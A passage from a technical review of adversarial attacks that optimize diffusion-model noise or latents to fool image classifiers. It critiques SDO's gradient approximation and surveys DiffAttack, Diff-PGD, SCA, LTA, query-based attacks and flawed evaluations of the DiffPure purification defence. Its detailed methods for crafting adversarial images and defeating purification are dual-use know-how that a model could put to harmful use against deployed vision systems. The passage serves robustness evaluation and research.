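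$$u_n=u_N+\sum_{t=n+1}^{N}h_t(u_t)$$

Picard iteration starts with guesses for all the states, computes every $h_t$ from them in parallel, and sums the results to get better guesses. The first round gives the correct $u_{N-1}$, because it depends only on the known starting noise. The second gives the correct $u_{N-2}$, and so on. After at most $N$ rounds, all the states match those of the ordinary sampler, and in practice the guesses are usually close enough much sooner.

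Now collect the unknown states into one vector, $U=(u_{N-1},\dots,u_0)$, and write one Picard round as $F(U,u_N)$. At the solution, $U=F(U,u_N)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to the starting noise gives

$$\frac{dU}{du_N}=(I-D)^{-1}B,\qquad\quad D=\frac{\partial F}{\partial U},\qquad B=\frac{\partial F}{\partial u_N}$$

The matrix $D$ describes how the computed states depend on one another, and $B$ describes how each depends directly on the starting noise. Inverting a matrix of this size looks expensive, but each state depends only on noisier ones. Every nonzero block of $D$ is therefore on one side of the diagonal, which makes $D$ strictly triangular. Multiplying it by itself $N$ times gives zero, so the inverse is a finite sum:

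$$(I-D)^{-1}=I+D+D^2+\cdots+D^{N-1}$$

SDO keeps the first term, $I$, and drops the rest. A chain of three steps shows what this discards. With $H_t$ for the derivative of $h_t$, the exact derivative of the image with respect to the noise is

$$\frac{du_0}{du_3}=\underbrace{(I+H_3)}_{\text{kept by SDO}}+\underbrace{(H_1+H_2)(I+H_3)}_{\text{from }D}+\underbrace{H_1H_2(I+H_3)}_{\text{from }D^2}$$

which is the ordinary product $(I+H_1)(I+H_2)(I+H_3)$ multiplied out. The derivatives $H_1$ and $H_2$ may be just as large as $H_3$. In a 50-step chain, the first discarded term contains 49 such derivatives, so the omission is not small merely because each step is.

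*Skip Connections Matter* (2020) expands the gradient of a residual network into paths in the same way. Its Skip Gradient Method has a similar name, but it applies to the layers of the classifier and does not involve diffusion sampling.

### The error bound

Dou and colleagues support the approximation with a bound on its error:

$$\big\|\nabla_{x_N}L-\widehat{\nabla_{x_N}L}\big\|\;\le\;\frac{\lambda^2\rho}{1-\lambda}$$

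The hat marks SDO's gradient, and $\rho$ here is a bound on the size of the loss gradient, not ACA's constant. Each Picard round must be a contraction, meaning that the distance between any two sets of guesses after the round is at most $\lambda$ times the distance before it, with $\lambda < 1$. The error is small when $\lambda$ is small.

The theorem's assumption can't hold as written. Dou and colleagues include $x_N$ among the states that Picard iteration updates, but its update copies the old value. Two sets of guesses that differ only in $x_N$ are therefore at least as far apart after a round, so the map isn't a contraction. The matrix $I-D$ is also singular, so the inverse in their derivation doesn't exist.

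Treating $x_N$ as an input, as in the derivation above, corrects the inverse but not the bound. The extra factor of $\lambda$ in the numerator came from bounding the effect of $x_N$ by $\lambda$, but that effect is now the matrix $B$, which contains $N$ copies of $I+H_N$ and whose norm (the most it can stretch any vector) is usually larger than 1. The bound also still requires the norm of $D$ to be below 1.

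Dou and colleagues argue that $\lambda$ is small because parallel samplers converge in a few rounds. But a strictly triangular matrix guarantees convergence within $N$ rounds whatever its norm. Consider a direction in which each of 30 steps multiplies the state by 0.9, so that $h_t(u)=-0.1u$. Starting from a guess of 1 for every state, ten Picard rounds, a third of the guaranteed 30, give 0.0429 for the finished value, which is within about 1% of the correct $0.9^{30}\approx0.0424$. Yet the norm of $D$ is about 1.9, so the contraction bound doesn't apply.

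SDO's derivative in this direction is 0.9, about 21 times the correct value. Adding the second term of the series would increase the error, because the sum becomes $0.9-2.61=-1.71$, which has the wrong sign. Adding the third term gives 1.94. The terms grow before they shrink, so fast convergence after ten rounds doesn't mean that the first term is close to the correct value.

### A chain with two directions

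Suppose that a 30-step chain has two independent directions. Each step leaves the first unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.9. If the classifier's gradient at the finished image is $(1,1)$, the three methods give these gradients for the starting noise:

| Gradient | First direction | Second direction | Cosine with exact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact | 1 | 0.042 | 1 |
| SDO | 1 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
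| Skip gradient | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For a small step of fixed length, it is also the fraction of the largest possible loss increase that the step achieves. An SDO step here increases the loss 77% as much as an exact step and uses just over a quarter of the compute, so several SDO steps could easily increase the loss more than one exact step. With 99 shrinking directions instead of one, and a loss gradient of 1 in each, the cosines fall to 0.49 for SDO and 0.48 for the skip gradient.

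PGD would make the same move with all three gradients in the table, because every entry is positive. This depends on the directions lining up with the individual numbers that the attacker changes. Suppose instead that there are two noise entries, and that the chain preserves changes that move them together and shrinks changes that move them in opposite directions. Let the classifier's gradient be 1 in the first of these directions and 1.2 in the second. Converted to the two entries, the gradients are:

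| Gradient | First entry | Second entry | PGD's move |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Exact | 0.74 | 0.67 | Both up |
| SDO | 1.47 | −0.06 | One up, one down |
| Skip gradient | 1.56 | −0.14 | One up, one down |

With the approximate gradients, PGD now moves the noise entirely along the direction that the chain almost erases. Once both entries reach the perturbation limit, the attack has raised the loss by only 5% as much as it would have with the exact gradient. More iterations don't help, because the error is the same each time and the perturbation stays the same.

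SDO did slightly better than the skip gradient in the first table because it kept one factor of 0.9. The example may be generous in this respect, because SDO keeps the derivative at the noisiest step, where the ideal network has little information about the image. In the Gaussian model, the best noise prediction has the derivative

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\bar\alpha_t s^2+1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

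in a direction where images have standard deviation $s$. Take a first step from $\bar\alpha_N=0.0047$ to 0.0059. The step's Jacobian is 1.000 for $s=1$ and 0.999 for $s=0.1$, so SDO gives the two directions nearly equal weight. Over the whole chain, the exact gradient gives the first about ten times as much. The kept derivative matters more for patterns that span the whole image, such as overall brightness, whose standard deviation can be in the tens. For $s=30$, SDO's factor rises to 1.10 and the exact one to about 13. If real networks behave similarly, SDO applied to nearly pure noise differs little from ACA's skip gradient, apart from scale.

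### SDO's attack on ResNet-50

Despite these errors, SDO easily beat AdjointDPM and DOODL, two methods that differentiate through the whole chain. AdjointDPM solves the adjoint equation, and DOODL backpropagates through a reversible chain. Dou and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate 100 images for each of 13 ImageNet classes at 128 by 128 pixels, and kept the 1,179 that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. They then changed the starting noise to make the classifier fail, using 30 sampling steps, 30 attack iterations and a limit of 0.1 on the change to each noise entry.

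| Method | Success rate | LPIPS | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SDO | 96.32% | 0.023 | 58.2 |
| AdjointDPM | 52.54% | 0.098 | 85.3 |
| DOODL | 51.61% | 0.084 | 70.4 |

LPIPS uses a neural network's internal features to measure how different two images look (lower is better). Dou and colleagues measured the Fréchet Inception Distance against ImageNet's validation images. SDO fooled the classifier far more often and changed the images less.

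SDO found an adversarial example within the limit for nearly every image. The baselines found none for almost half of the images, so they missed these examples unless their different samplers removed them.

Dou and colleagues also measured the resources needed to compute one gradient with respect to $x_N$ on an A100:

| Model | Measure | SDO | AdjointDPM | DOODL |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pixel diffusion | Time | 1.62 s | 18.73 s | 29.96 s |
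| Pixel diffusion | Memory | 6.12 GB | 9.37 GB | 11.25 GB |
| Latent diffusion | Time | 1.91 s | 17.12 s | 27.20 s |
| Latent diffusion | Memory | 10.33 GB | 15.88 GB | 18.59 GB |

SDO was 11.6 times as fast as AdjointDPM on the pixel model and 9 times as fast on the latent one, a larger difference than you would expect from the number of network calls. With 50 steps, as in most of the other experiments, an adjoint gradient with one call per step needs 200 calls and SDO needs 52, a ratio of 3.8. DOODL needs about 400 calls, 7.7 times as many as SDO, but it took 18.5 times as long on the pixel model and 14.2 times as long on the latent one.

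The derivatives SDO skips therefore explain only part of each measured speed-up. The adjoint solver may make more than one network call per step, and general-purpose solver software adds overhead. At SDO's rate of about 31 milliseconds per call on the pixel model, AdjointDPM's 18.73 seconds would be enough for about 600 calls, three times the expected number. A well-implemented exact gradient with checkpointing should take only about four times as long as SDO, or six to seven seconds on this model.

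Checkpointing should also need about as much memory as SDO, because the states it saves are small. The reported memory saving of about 35% is relative to AdjointDPM, so an attacker could get a similar saving from checkpointing without losing accuracy.

### Why the cheaper gradient won

If the search works properly, a better gradient should help. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses this to test for misleading gradients, since a BPDA attack should outperform PGD with the full gradient only if something is wrong with the full gradient. In the paper's check, on one picture of a panda and one of a frog, PGD with the full gradient always did better. By the same reasoning, SDO's large lead suggests that something went wrong in the baseline attacks.

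Dou and colleagues suspect exploding gradients, which SDO avoids by leaving out almost all of the product. Their evidence is the plot of gradient norms mentioned earlier, in which SDO's norm stays stable. However, the plot shows gradients with respect to the network's weights, not the starting noise.

The step size is another possible cause, because the attack used plain gradient descent, whose steps scale with the gradient's length. SDO's published code tracks gradients through the sampler's own arithmetic, which multiplies the gradient by $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{N-1}}$ for DDIM steps. This factor is about 13 if $\bar\alpha_{N-1}=0.0059$, and larger for noise schedules that end closer to pure noise. The baselines' gradients may have had quite different lengths, so the same learning rate may not suit all three methods.

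The baselines changed the images more than SDO did, with LPIPS scores about four times as high, yet they failed more often. It is therefore unlikely that they failed because they moved too little. Steps that were too long or badly aimed would explain the result. If so, a smaller learning rate might have helped. Dou and colleagues report no separate tuning for each method. In the earlier face-morphing experiments, however, the learning rate alone made the difference between an adjoint attack that barely beat the old methods and one that nearly always succeeded.

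The other experiments on latents, which used Adam, an optimizer that largely cancels differences in gradient scale, give mixed evidence about step size. When images were optimized for a model that predicts aesthetic ratings, SDO raised the score from 6.27 to 9.13, compared with 9.02 for DOODL and 8.96 for AdjointDPM, so the baselines achieved about 95% of SDO's improvement. But when images were optimized to match the style of a reference picture, SDO reduced the style loss to 268, compared with 357 for DOODL and 397 for AdjointDPM. Scale alone therefore probably doesn't explain every advantage. Both experiments also optimized a latent 60% of the way up the noise schedule, where the chain is shorter and the derivative that SDO keeps carries more information about the picture.

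Neither baseline computed the exact gradient of the DDIM chain. AdjointDPM approximates the derivative of a continuous equation, and DOODL differentiates a different sampler, whose inversion magnifies rounding errors. Dou and colleagues call both methods full backpropagation, but the methods' poor results could come from these errors rather than from the exact gradient. The experiment is good evidence that SDO beats AdjointDPM and DOODL at these settings, but it doesn't establish that SDO beats exact backpropagation.

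The missing baseline is an attack that uses the exact gradient, computed with checkpointing through the same 30-step DDIM chain. Over 30 iterations, it would need 3,600 network calls, compared with about 960 for SDO. To separate the effect of the gradient's direction from that of its scale, both attacks could use PGD's sign updates with the same step sizes, and experimenters could record the cosine between the two gradients at each iteration. A second comparison could give both attacks the same compute, which would allow the exact attack only eight iterations to SDO's 30.

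## Shorter sampling chains and attacks that do not differentiate the chain

An attacker who controls the sampler can shorten it. With checkpointing, an exact gradient through 50 guided steps takes 400 network calls, while one through five takes 40. The shorter chain's gradient is just as exact, because the attacker also uses those five steps to make the image that the classifier receives. But they form a different generator, which may reproduce the original photograph less faithfully, allow smaller changes to it or produce worse pictures. (Against a purification defence, the defender sets the chain, and the attacker can shorten only a surrogate used for the gradients.)

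### Inverting part of the way

Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack shortens the chain by starting from a partly noised latent, five steps into a 20-step DDIM sampler. It optimizes that latent for 30 iterations at a learning rate of 0.01 and differentiates all five steps in each iteration. Checkpointing increases the network calls needed for one image's guided gradients from 900 to 1,200.

Five steps can change an image more when the sampler has fewer steps in total. If the steps are evenly spaced over Stable Diffusion's 1,000 noise levels, five of them cover 100 levels in a 50-step sampler, 250 in a 20-step one and 500 in a 10-step one. At the starting latent, $\bar\alpha$ is then about 0.9, 0.7 or 0.3, so longer steps leave less of the original picture in the latent. Chen and colleagues reduced the total number of steps so that the attack could change the image more.

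Longer steps also make the inversion less accurate. In the earlier example of $dx/dt=-3x$, running Euler's method over one unit of time and back recovers 63% of the starting value with 20 steps, 39% with ten and 11% with five. The example exaggerates the error for a diffusion model, but the cause is the same. DiffAttack reduces the error by tuning the empty prompt's embedding, as ACA does. Adding this tuning and the self-attention control lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance from 66.7 to 62.3. The unmodified photographs scored 57.8.

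The attack minimizes a loss with three terms:

$$-10\,J\;+\;10{,}000\,V\;+\;100\,\|S-S_{\text{fix}}\|_2^2$$

Here $J$ is the classifier's cross-entropy, and $S$ and $S_{\text{fix}}$ are the self-attention maps for the altered and the original latent. $V$ is the variance of the cross-attention maps, which link the caption's words to positions in the image. When this variance is low, attention is spread evenly, so the diffusion model no longer connects the caption's object to its place in the image. Chen and colleagues hoped that images that disrupt this connection would also fool unfamiliar classifiers. The term lowered those classifiers' average accuracy only slightly, from 66.5% to 65.4%.

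The last two terms depend on maps inside the denoising network. ACA's skip gradient can't optimize them because it doesn't capture how those maps change with the latent. DiffAttack therefore needs network derivatives even where a constant would be good enough for the classifier's loss.

DiffAttack left between 1.8% and 13.9% of images correctly classified by the classifier used to build them, depending on which of six classifiers that was. Five pixel-based attacks left between 0% and 2.7%. Likely causes of the difference are DiffAttack's limited number of iterations, its structure term and the small range of images that five steps can reach. An approximate derivative can't explain it, because DiffAttack differentiates all five steps. Chen and colleagues also tried changing the text embedding instead of the latent, but the resulting images transferred poorly.

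### Adding noise instead of inverting

Diff-PGD, the attack in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, needs no inversion. In its standard setting, each iteration adds fresh noise up to the third level of a 50-step sampler and removes it with three DDIM steps. Each of the ten PGD steps changes every pixel by 2/255 and keeps the total change within 16/255.

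It produces two images. The optimized image stays within the pixel limit but looks noisier. Denoising it once more gives the second image, which looks more natural but may exceed the limit. The success rates were 100% against ViT-Base and 99.6% against BEiT-Large, both vision transformers. Each iteration uses new noise, so each gradient reflects a single random run, but the runs differ little because there are only three light denoising steps.

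The added noise erases fine detail, and the diffusion model fills in plausible detail of its own. With three steps out of 50, little detail is lost, but the range of possible edits is also small. For style transfer and printed patches, the attack instead uses two steps of a 10-step sampler, which covers 20% of the noise schedule rather than 6% and leaves one fewer step to differentiate. The original, more accurate version of the method would take 100 or more small steps over a similar range, which the paper rules out because it would need too much memory. The attack can also replace the short chain's derivative with a constant.

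Diff-PGD's images also survive purification better than ordinary PGD's. When a five-step purifier cleaned the images before ResNet-50 classified them, 35% of PGD's images still fooled the classifier, compared with 88% of Diff-PGD's optimized images and 72% of its denoised ones. On four other classifiers, the rates were 17% to 26% for PGD and 28% to 38% for Diff-PGD. Diff-PGD did better partly because it had optimized its images to work after a very similar noise-and-denoise chain.

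### Faster solvers and distilled models

A better numerical solver can cover the whole noise schedule in fewer steps. DDIM, like Euler's method, keeps the network's current prediction fixed for the entire step. A second-order solver also uses the previous prediction to estimate how the direction is changing. On $dx/dt=-3x$, whose correct final value is 0.050, ten Euler steps give 0.028, while ten steps of a simple second-order rule give 0.053 with the same number of slope evaluations. Each network output now affects two steps, so the backward pass adds both contributions, but it still goes through each network call only once.

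*SCA* uses such a solver, DPM-Solver++, to sample in 10 to 20 steps. DDIM inversion would be inaccurate with so few, so SCA inverts photographs in another way. It first makes a noisy version of the photograph at every level, drawing the noise independently each time. It then calculates the random term that each sampling step would need to land exactly on the next version:

$$z_t=\frac{x_{t-1}-\hat\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

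where $\hat\mu_t$ is the solver's prediction and $\sigma_t$ the size of the random term. With these terms stored, the chain reproduces the photograph however few steps it has, because each $z_t$ absorbs the error of its step.

The stored terms also limit the range of edits, because they keep pulling the result back to the original. When SCA ran without a text prompt, the output was almost identical to the photograph and the attack failed. With a short caption, the picture changed too much. The standard version uses a long caption written by LLaVA-NeXT, a model that describes images.

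Distillation shortens the chain further by training a new network to do the work of many sampling steps at once. Consistency models, which Yang Song and colleagues introduced in 2023, map any state on a sampling path directly to the finished image. Computing a gradient through one call to such a model takes about as much compute as three network calls and needs no checkpointing. Thirty attack iterations would take about 90 calls, compared with 6,000 for a checkpointed 50-step chain without guidance. ReNO, a 2024 method, optimizes the starting noise of one-step image generators in this way, but uses a human preference score in place of the classifier's loss. The diffusion attacks described in this section, including one from 2026, all use undistilled networks.

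A distilled model may not be able to reproduce a given photograph. DDIM inversion relies on the model's predictions barely changing between small steps, so it can't approximately reverse a single large step. The attacker would have to search for a suitable starting noise, or add noise to the photograph as Diff-PGD does and lose some detail. One-step models also tend to make less detailed pictures than their teachers. Using two to four steps helps, but consistency samplers add new noise between steps. The attacker has to keep that noise fixed, and the starting noise has less influence on the result.

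An accurate one-step distillation of a sampling chain is as sensitive to changes in the noise as the chain itself. If the chain amplifies some change 117-fold, the distilled copy must too. The copy's gradient takes less computation, but it may still be accurate only for very small changes in the noise.

### Differentiating only the last steps

The fine-tuning methods mentioned earlier, which differentiate only the last few steps of a long chain, use a technique called truncated backpropagation. Clark and colleagues' DRaFT can differentiate a fixed number $m$ of final steps, while Prabhudesai and colleagues' AlignProp draws the number at random for each update. Both optimize the network's weights $\theta$, whose gradient is a sum over the denoising steps:

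$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_{t=1}^{N} b_t\left(\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} g_{t-1}$$

The term for step $t$ needs only $g_{t-1}$, so stopping after $m$ steps gives the first $m$ terms exactly and drops the others.

The gradient for the starting noise $x_N$ is $g_N$ alone, so truncation at $g_m$ gives the attacker no gradient for $x_N$. AlignProp's random truncation doesn't help, because any draw below $N$ also stops before reaching the starting noise.

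An attacker can still use $g_m$ by optimizing $x_m$ instead of $x_N$, which is what Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack does. Another option is to keep each skipped step's arithmetic while leaving out its network derivative:

$$\nabla_{x_N}L\;\approx\;\Big(\prod_{t=m+1}^{N}a_t\Big)\,g_m$$

This is nearly the opposite of SDO, which keeps the network derivative at the noisy end of the chain. In the earlier Gaussian model, the clean end matters more for fine detail. The exact gradient gives a direction in which images have standard deviation 1 about ten times as much weight as one in which they have standard deviation 0.1, while SDO weights the two nearly equally. Keeping the last 18 of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion's schedule gives a ratio of about seven.

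The truncated gradient is less accurate for a whole-image pattern with a standard deviation of 30. The exact gradient gives this pattern about 13 times the weight of the first direction, but the truncated gradient gives it only 1.4 times the weight, because the early steps determine such patterns. With checkpointing, the truncated gradient would take about 104 network calls, half as many as the exact gradient and twice as many as SDO. These figures are for the Gaussian model, and a real network could behave differently.

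### Estimating the gradient from random directions

Instead of differentiating its chain, SCA runs it several times from slightly different starting points. Let $\Omega$ be the sampling chain and $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_R$ be random directions. The estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{R\,\sigma}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Big(\nabla_{x_0}L\cdot\big[\Omega(x_N+\sigma\delta_r)-\Omega(x_N)\big]\Big)\,\delta_r$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the finished image when the starting noise moves a small distance $\sigma$ along $\delta_r$. Multiplying it by the classifier's gradient gives the approximate change in the loss. The sum weights each random direction by how fast the loss rises along it. This requires an ordinary backward pass through the classifier but only forward passes through the diffusion model.

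As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the formula approaches $\frac1R\sum_r(g\cdot\delta_r)\,\delta_r$, where $g$ is the exact gradient. If the random directions satisfy $\mathbb E[\delta\delta^\top]=I$, the expected value of this expression is $g$. The paper describes the estimate as unbiased when $\sigma$ goes to zero and the number of directions goes to infinity. The first limit is enough to make it unbiased, but the estimate is extremely noisy without many directions.

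To see how noisy, let $d$ be the number of entries in the latent. Each direction reveals one number about a vector with $d$ unknown entries, and everything else in $\delta_r$ is random. With Gaussian directions, the cosine between the estimate and the exact gradient is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{R}{R+d}}$$

A 512 by 512 pixel image has a latent with $d=16{,}384$ entries, so ten directions give a cosine of 0.025. The table compares this with using more directions and with backpropagation, for a 20-step chain without guidance.

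| Method | Cosine with exact gradient | Network calls per gradient |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 random directions | 0.025 | 220 |
| 100 random directions | 0.078 | 2,020 |
| 1,000 random directions | 0.24 | 20,020 |
| 5,500 random directions | 0.50 | 110,020 |
| Exact, with checkpointing | 1 | 80 |

SCA avoids backpropagation because backpropagation ran out of memory, but checkpointing would have solved that problem. Backpropagation with checkpointing would also need less compute than the random gradient estimate if the estimate used more than three directions. The paper gives neither the number of directions nor $\sigma$, but its reported time of about ten seconds per image rules out thousands of directions.

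Like ACA, SCA adds momentum and then uses only the sign of each entry. If the entries are roughly Gaussian, a cosine of 0.025 means that 50.8% of the signs are right, about 130 more of the 16,384 than chance would give. One such step raises the loss about 2.5% as much as a step that uses the exact signs. Momentum combines the directions from successive iterations. Over ten iterations with ten directions each, it could raise the cosine to about 0.08 if the true gradient stayed the same.

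SCA still fooled the classifier used to build the images 89.0% to 94.5% of the time, with ten iterations, a step size of 0.04 and a limit of 0.1 on each noise entry. If it did use only a few directions, it most plausibly succeeded because undefended classifiers are easy to fool. A small part of a large change to the noise can be enough to fool them if it is in the right direction.

SCA also tested the skip gradient in the same attack, with ViT-B as the substitute classifier. The skip gradient fooled ViT-B on 59.6% of images, and the random estimate fooled it on 89.0%. Averaged over ViT-B and four other classifiers, the rates were 30.7% and 63.2%. This is direct evidence against the skip gradient in a short chain with stored noise terms, but that chain differs considerably from the 50-step DDIM chain for which ACA introduced the method. The test didn't include the exact gradient, so it doesn't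 show how much better an attack using it would have done.

A third condition, without any gradient estimate, reached 12.3% on ViT-B, barely above the 8.9% error rate on clean images. SCA's normalization removes any constant, so this condition must have ignored the sampler in some way beyond omitting the skip gradient's constant.

SCA's reported lead over ACA comes mostly from how the paper calculates the averages. The SCA averages include the classifier used to build the adversarial images, where attack success is highest, while the ACA averages exclude it. The table shows averages recalculated without that classifier.

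| Substitute classifier | ACA | SCA, reported | SCA, without the substitute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MobileViT-S | 56.9% | 60.9% | 57.5% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 54.4% | 58.4% | 54.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 59.5% | 62.6% | 59.3% |
| ViT-B | 58.7% | 61.8% | 58.7% |

The two attacks therefore transfer about equally well. SCA changes the images much less, with an LPIPS distance of 0.14 from the originals, compared with 0.60 for ACA. This smaller change is more likely due to SCA's new inversion method and longer captions than to its gradient estimate.

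### Differentiating only the decoder

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the denoising network. The attack, LTA, encodes a photograph with Stable Diffusion's encoder, changes the latent and decodes it. For a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, the latent has 4,096 entries. The gradient passes through the classifier and the decoder, so there is no sampling chain to store or recompute.

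LTA takes 150 steps with the Adam optimizer. At each step, it resizes and crops the decoded image in four random ways and averages the classifier's loss over the four results, a form of EOT that stops the attack from relying on one exact image size. A penalty discourages pixel changes above 16/255. Every ten steps, the attack slightly blurs the change to the latent to remove small artefacts.

With ResNet-50 as the substitute, LTA fooled the other eight classifiers 88.7% of the time on average. The best pixel-based attack, BFA, reached 82.2%, and Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack reached 45.9%. When DiffPure cleaned the images first, LTA's success rate was 63.9% and DiffAttack's was 35.5%. Evidently, an attack on a generator's latent can transfer well without the denoising chain or its gradient.

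But LTA's images look much less natural. Shaar and colleagues showed participants one image at a time and asked whether it was original or modified. Participants judged 57.0% of DiffAttack's images to be original, compared with 19.0% of LTA's and 91.5% of the clean photographs. The study had only eight participants and 50 images per method, but the difference between the attacks is large.

The penalty also doesn't enforce the pixel limit. If every pixel stays within 16/255 of the original, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image error, can't fall below 24.0 dB. Encoding and decoding the photograph alone lowers the ratio to 26.0 dB, and LTA lowers it further, to an average of 22.3 dB. LTA can therefore change pixels more than a pixel attack with a strict limit of 16/255, which accounts for some of its advantage.

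Changing the attack's own settings produces the same trade-off. Optimizing the latent without the penalty, the random transformations or the blur gave an average success rate of 96.8% (this time including ResNet-50) and a ratio of 19.9 dB. Adding only the blur raised the ratio to 23.0 dB and lowered the success rate to 82.0%. The full attack's success rate was in between, at 89.9%. DiffAttack's denoising steps limit this kind of visible damage because the diffusion model keeps moving the latent back towards a natural picture.

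### Querying the classifier after each step

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* chooses its adversarial changes to the latent without a gradient from the classifier, the decoder or the denoising network. Like DiffAttack, it first inverts a photograph through the last five steps of a 20-step DDIM sampler and tunes the empty prompt's embedding. This tuning does use gradients through the denoising network. It then changes the latent before the first denoising step and after each of the five steps, using the target classifier's output probabilities to choose each change.

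One of its estimators, ZOsignSGD, compares the classifier's response before and after small random changes $u_1,\dots,u_q$ to the current latent:

$$\hat g_t=\frac{1}{q\,\eta}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\big[s(x_t+\eta u_k)-s(x_t)\big]\,u_k$$

Here $s$ is the log-probability of the most likely wrong label, and $\eta$ is the size of the test change. At each of the six points, the attack adjusts each entry of the latent by at most 0.1, according to the signs of $\hat g_t$, and then continues denoising.

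The formula resembles SCA's, but each test takes much less computation. SCA reruns the whole sampling chain for every direction, while this attack decodes the partly denoised latent and queries the classifier. Denoising takes only ten network calls per image, not counting those for inversion and embedding tuning. Like classifier guidance, the estimate ignores how the remaining denoising steps will alter the change. This is reasonable near the end of the chain, where the decoded latents already look like pictures.

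The next table gives the average accuracy of eleven target classifiers, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The transfer attacks have no access to the target. APA-GC, the strongest transfer attack in the table, combines gradients from several diffusion steps.

| Attack | Queries per image | Accuracy | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | – | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack | 0 | 39.4% | 65.4 |
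| ACA | 0 | 38.6% | 64.8 |
| APA-GC | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| ZOsignSGD on the latent | Up to 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| ZOsignSGD on the latent | Up to 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |

Another version steers the denoising towards the most likely wrong label, which takes one extra query per step. With the larger budget, it lowered accuracy to 6.1%, but the distance rose to 67.4 because features of the wrong class appeared in the image.

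The comparison favours the query attack because it gets feedback from the classifier it has to fool, while DiffAttack's accurate gradients come from a substitute classifier. The estimation method also affects the result. With up to 360 queries, estimators that change the whole latent at once left accuracy between 21.3% and 26.6%, while SimBA, which tests one entry at a time, left it at 79.6%.

Even the good estimates are rough. The latent of a 224 by 224 pixel image has 3,136 entries, so using all 60 queries at one point for a single estimate would give a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with the true local gradient. Six rounds of such feedback still made most images fool the classifier, which supports the explanation that SCA succeeds because undefended classifiers are easy to fool.

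## Gradient errors in tests of diffusion purification

DiffPure shows how much an inaccurate gradient can inflate a defence's robust accuracy. Its measured robust accuracy has fallen several times since 2022, although the defence has not changed. Better gradients caused part of the fall. The rest came from longer attacks, more EOT samples, different classifiers and looser definitions of a successful attack, and most papers changed several of these at once.

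On CIFAR-10, DiffPure noises each image a tenth of the way along the noise schedule, then removes the noise in 100 small random steps. Nie and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, using gradients from the adjoint method. With WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier and a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel, they reported a robust accuracy of 70.64%. (All the CIFAR-10 results below use the same limit.)

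### Lee and Kim's surrogate chain

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether the adjoint method gives an attacker good gradients. Plain backpropagation through all 100 steps was impossible for them, because 20 steps already filled a 40 GB card. They therefore used a surrogate chain, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps. Each attack iteration works as follows:

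1. Add noise to the current image, up to the level that DiffPure uses.
2. Remove the noise in 20 steps instead of 100, storing the computation graph.
3. Classify the result and backpropagate the loss to the image's pixels.
4. Repeat with new noise until there are 20 gradients, average them and take one PGD step.

After 200 iterations, the finished image goes through the original 100-step defence. The gradient is exact for the surrogate chain but approximate for DiffPure, so its usefulness depends on how similarly the two chains respond to changes in the pixels. By the usual count, each of the 20 gradients takes 60 network calls, compared with 400 for an exact DiffPure gradient with checkpointing.

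DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% under PGD with adjoint gradients and 46.84% under PGD with surrogate gradients. The attack algorithm, classifier and scoring were the same, so the gradient accounts for the 27.54-point difference. Lee and Kim also varied the surrogate's length and tested a deterministic version of DiffPure, which adds random noise to the image but none during denoising.

| Defence | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
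|---|---|---:|
| 100 random steps | Adjoint | 74.38% |
| 100 random steps | Surrogate, 20 steps | 46.84% |
| 100 random steps | Surrogate, 10 steps | 50.12% |
| 100 random steps | Surrogate, 4 steps | 62.93% |
| 10 deterministic steps | Adjoint | 70.47% |
| 10 deterministic steps | Exact | 35.96% |
| 10 deterministic steps | Surrogate, 4 steps | 36.41% |

The deterministic rows are the clearest test of the adjoint method, because ten steps fit in memory and the comparison can include the exact gradient. Replacing the exact gradient with the adjoint gradient, with nothing else changed, overstated robust accuracy by 34.5 points. The adjoint method's errors should be large with only ten steps and much smaller with 100. The 27.5-point gap at 100 steps therefore suggests an additional problem with the numerical solver, which Lee and Kim blame for the errors.

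The four-step surrogate was almost as good as the exact gradient against the deterministic defence, but poor against the random one. In *ADBM*, which proposes a rival purifier, cutting DiffPure's random sampler from 100 steps to five lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.49% to 68.75%, while a deterministic sampler lost only about a point. This suggests that the surrogate did poorly because a random chain with very few steps is a bad purifier, so its gradient comes from a system that behaves quite differently from the defence. Otherwise, the surrogate doesn't have to match the defence closely. When Lee and Kim attacked a random sampler with gradients from a deterministic one, robust accuracy rose only from 44.77% to 46.68%.

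The corrected figures also reversed conclusions about which defences work. DiffPure, with a reported robust accuracy of 70.64%, had appeared to beat classifiers trained on adversarial examples, the best of which reach about 63% to 66% with the same architecture, but its corrected accuracy of 46.84% is far below theirs. Nie and colleagues had found that purification further improved such classifiers, but in the new tests it lowered the robust accuracy of one from 69.03% to 58.24%. The conclusion also reversed for SODEF, a defence built on a differential equation rather than a diffusion model. Its robust accuracy was above the bare classifier's 53.69% when AutoAttack used adjoint gradients (57.76%), but below it with direct backpropagation (49.28%).

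The attack algorithm mattered almost as much as the gradient. With the same kind of surrogate gradient, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack (100 iterations) and 46.84% under PGD (200 iterations). It is therefore misleading to treat the gradient as the only cause of the drop from Nie and colleagues' 70.64% to 46.84%, because the attack also changed from AutoAttack to PGD.

### Extra losses and longer attacks

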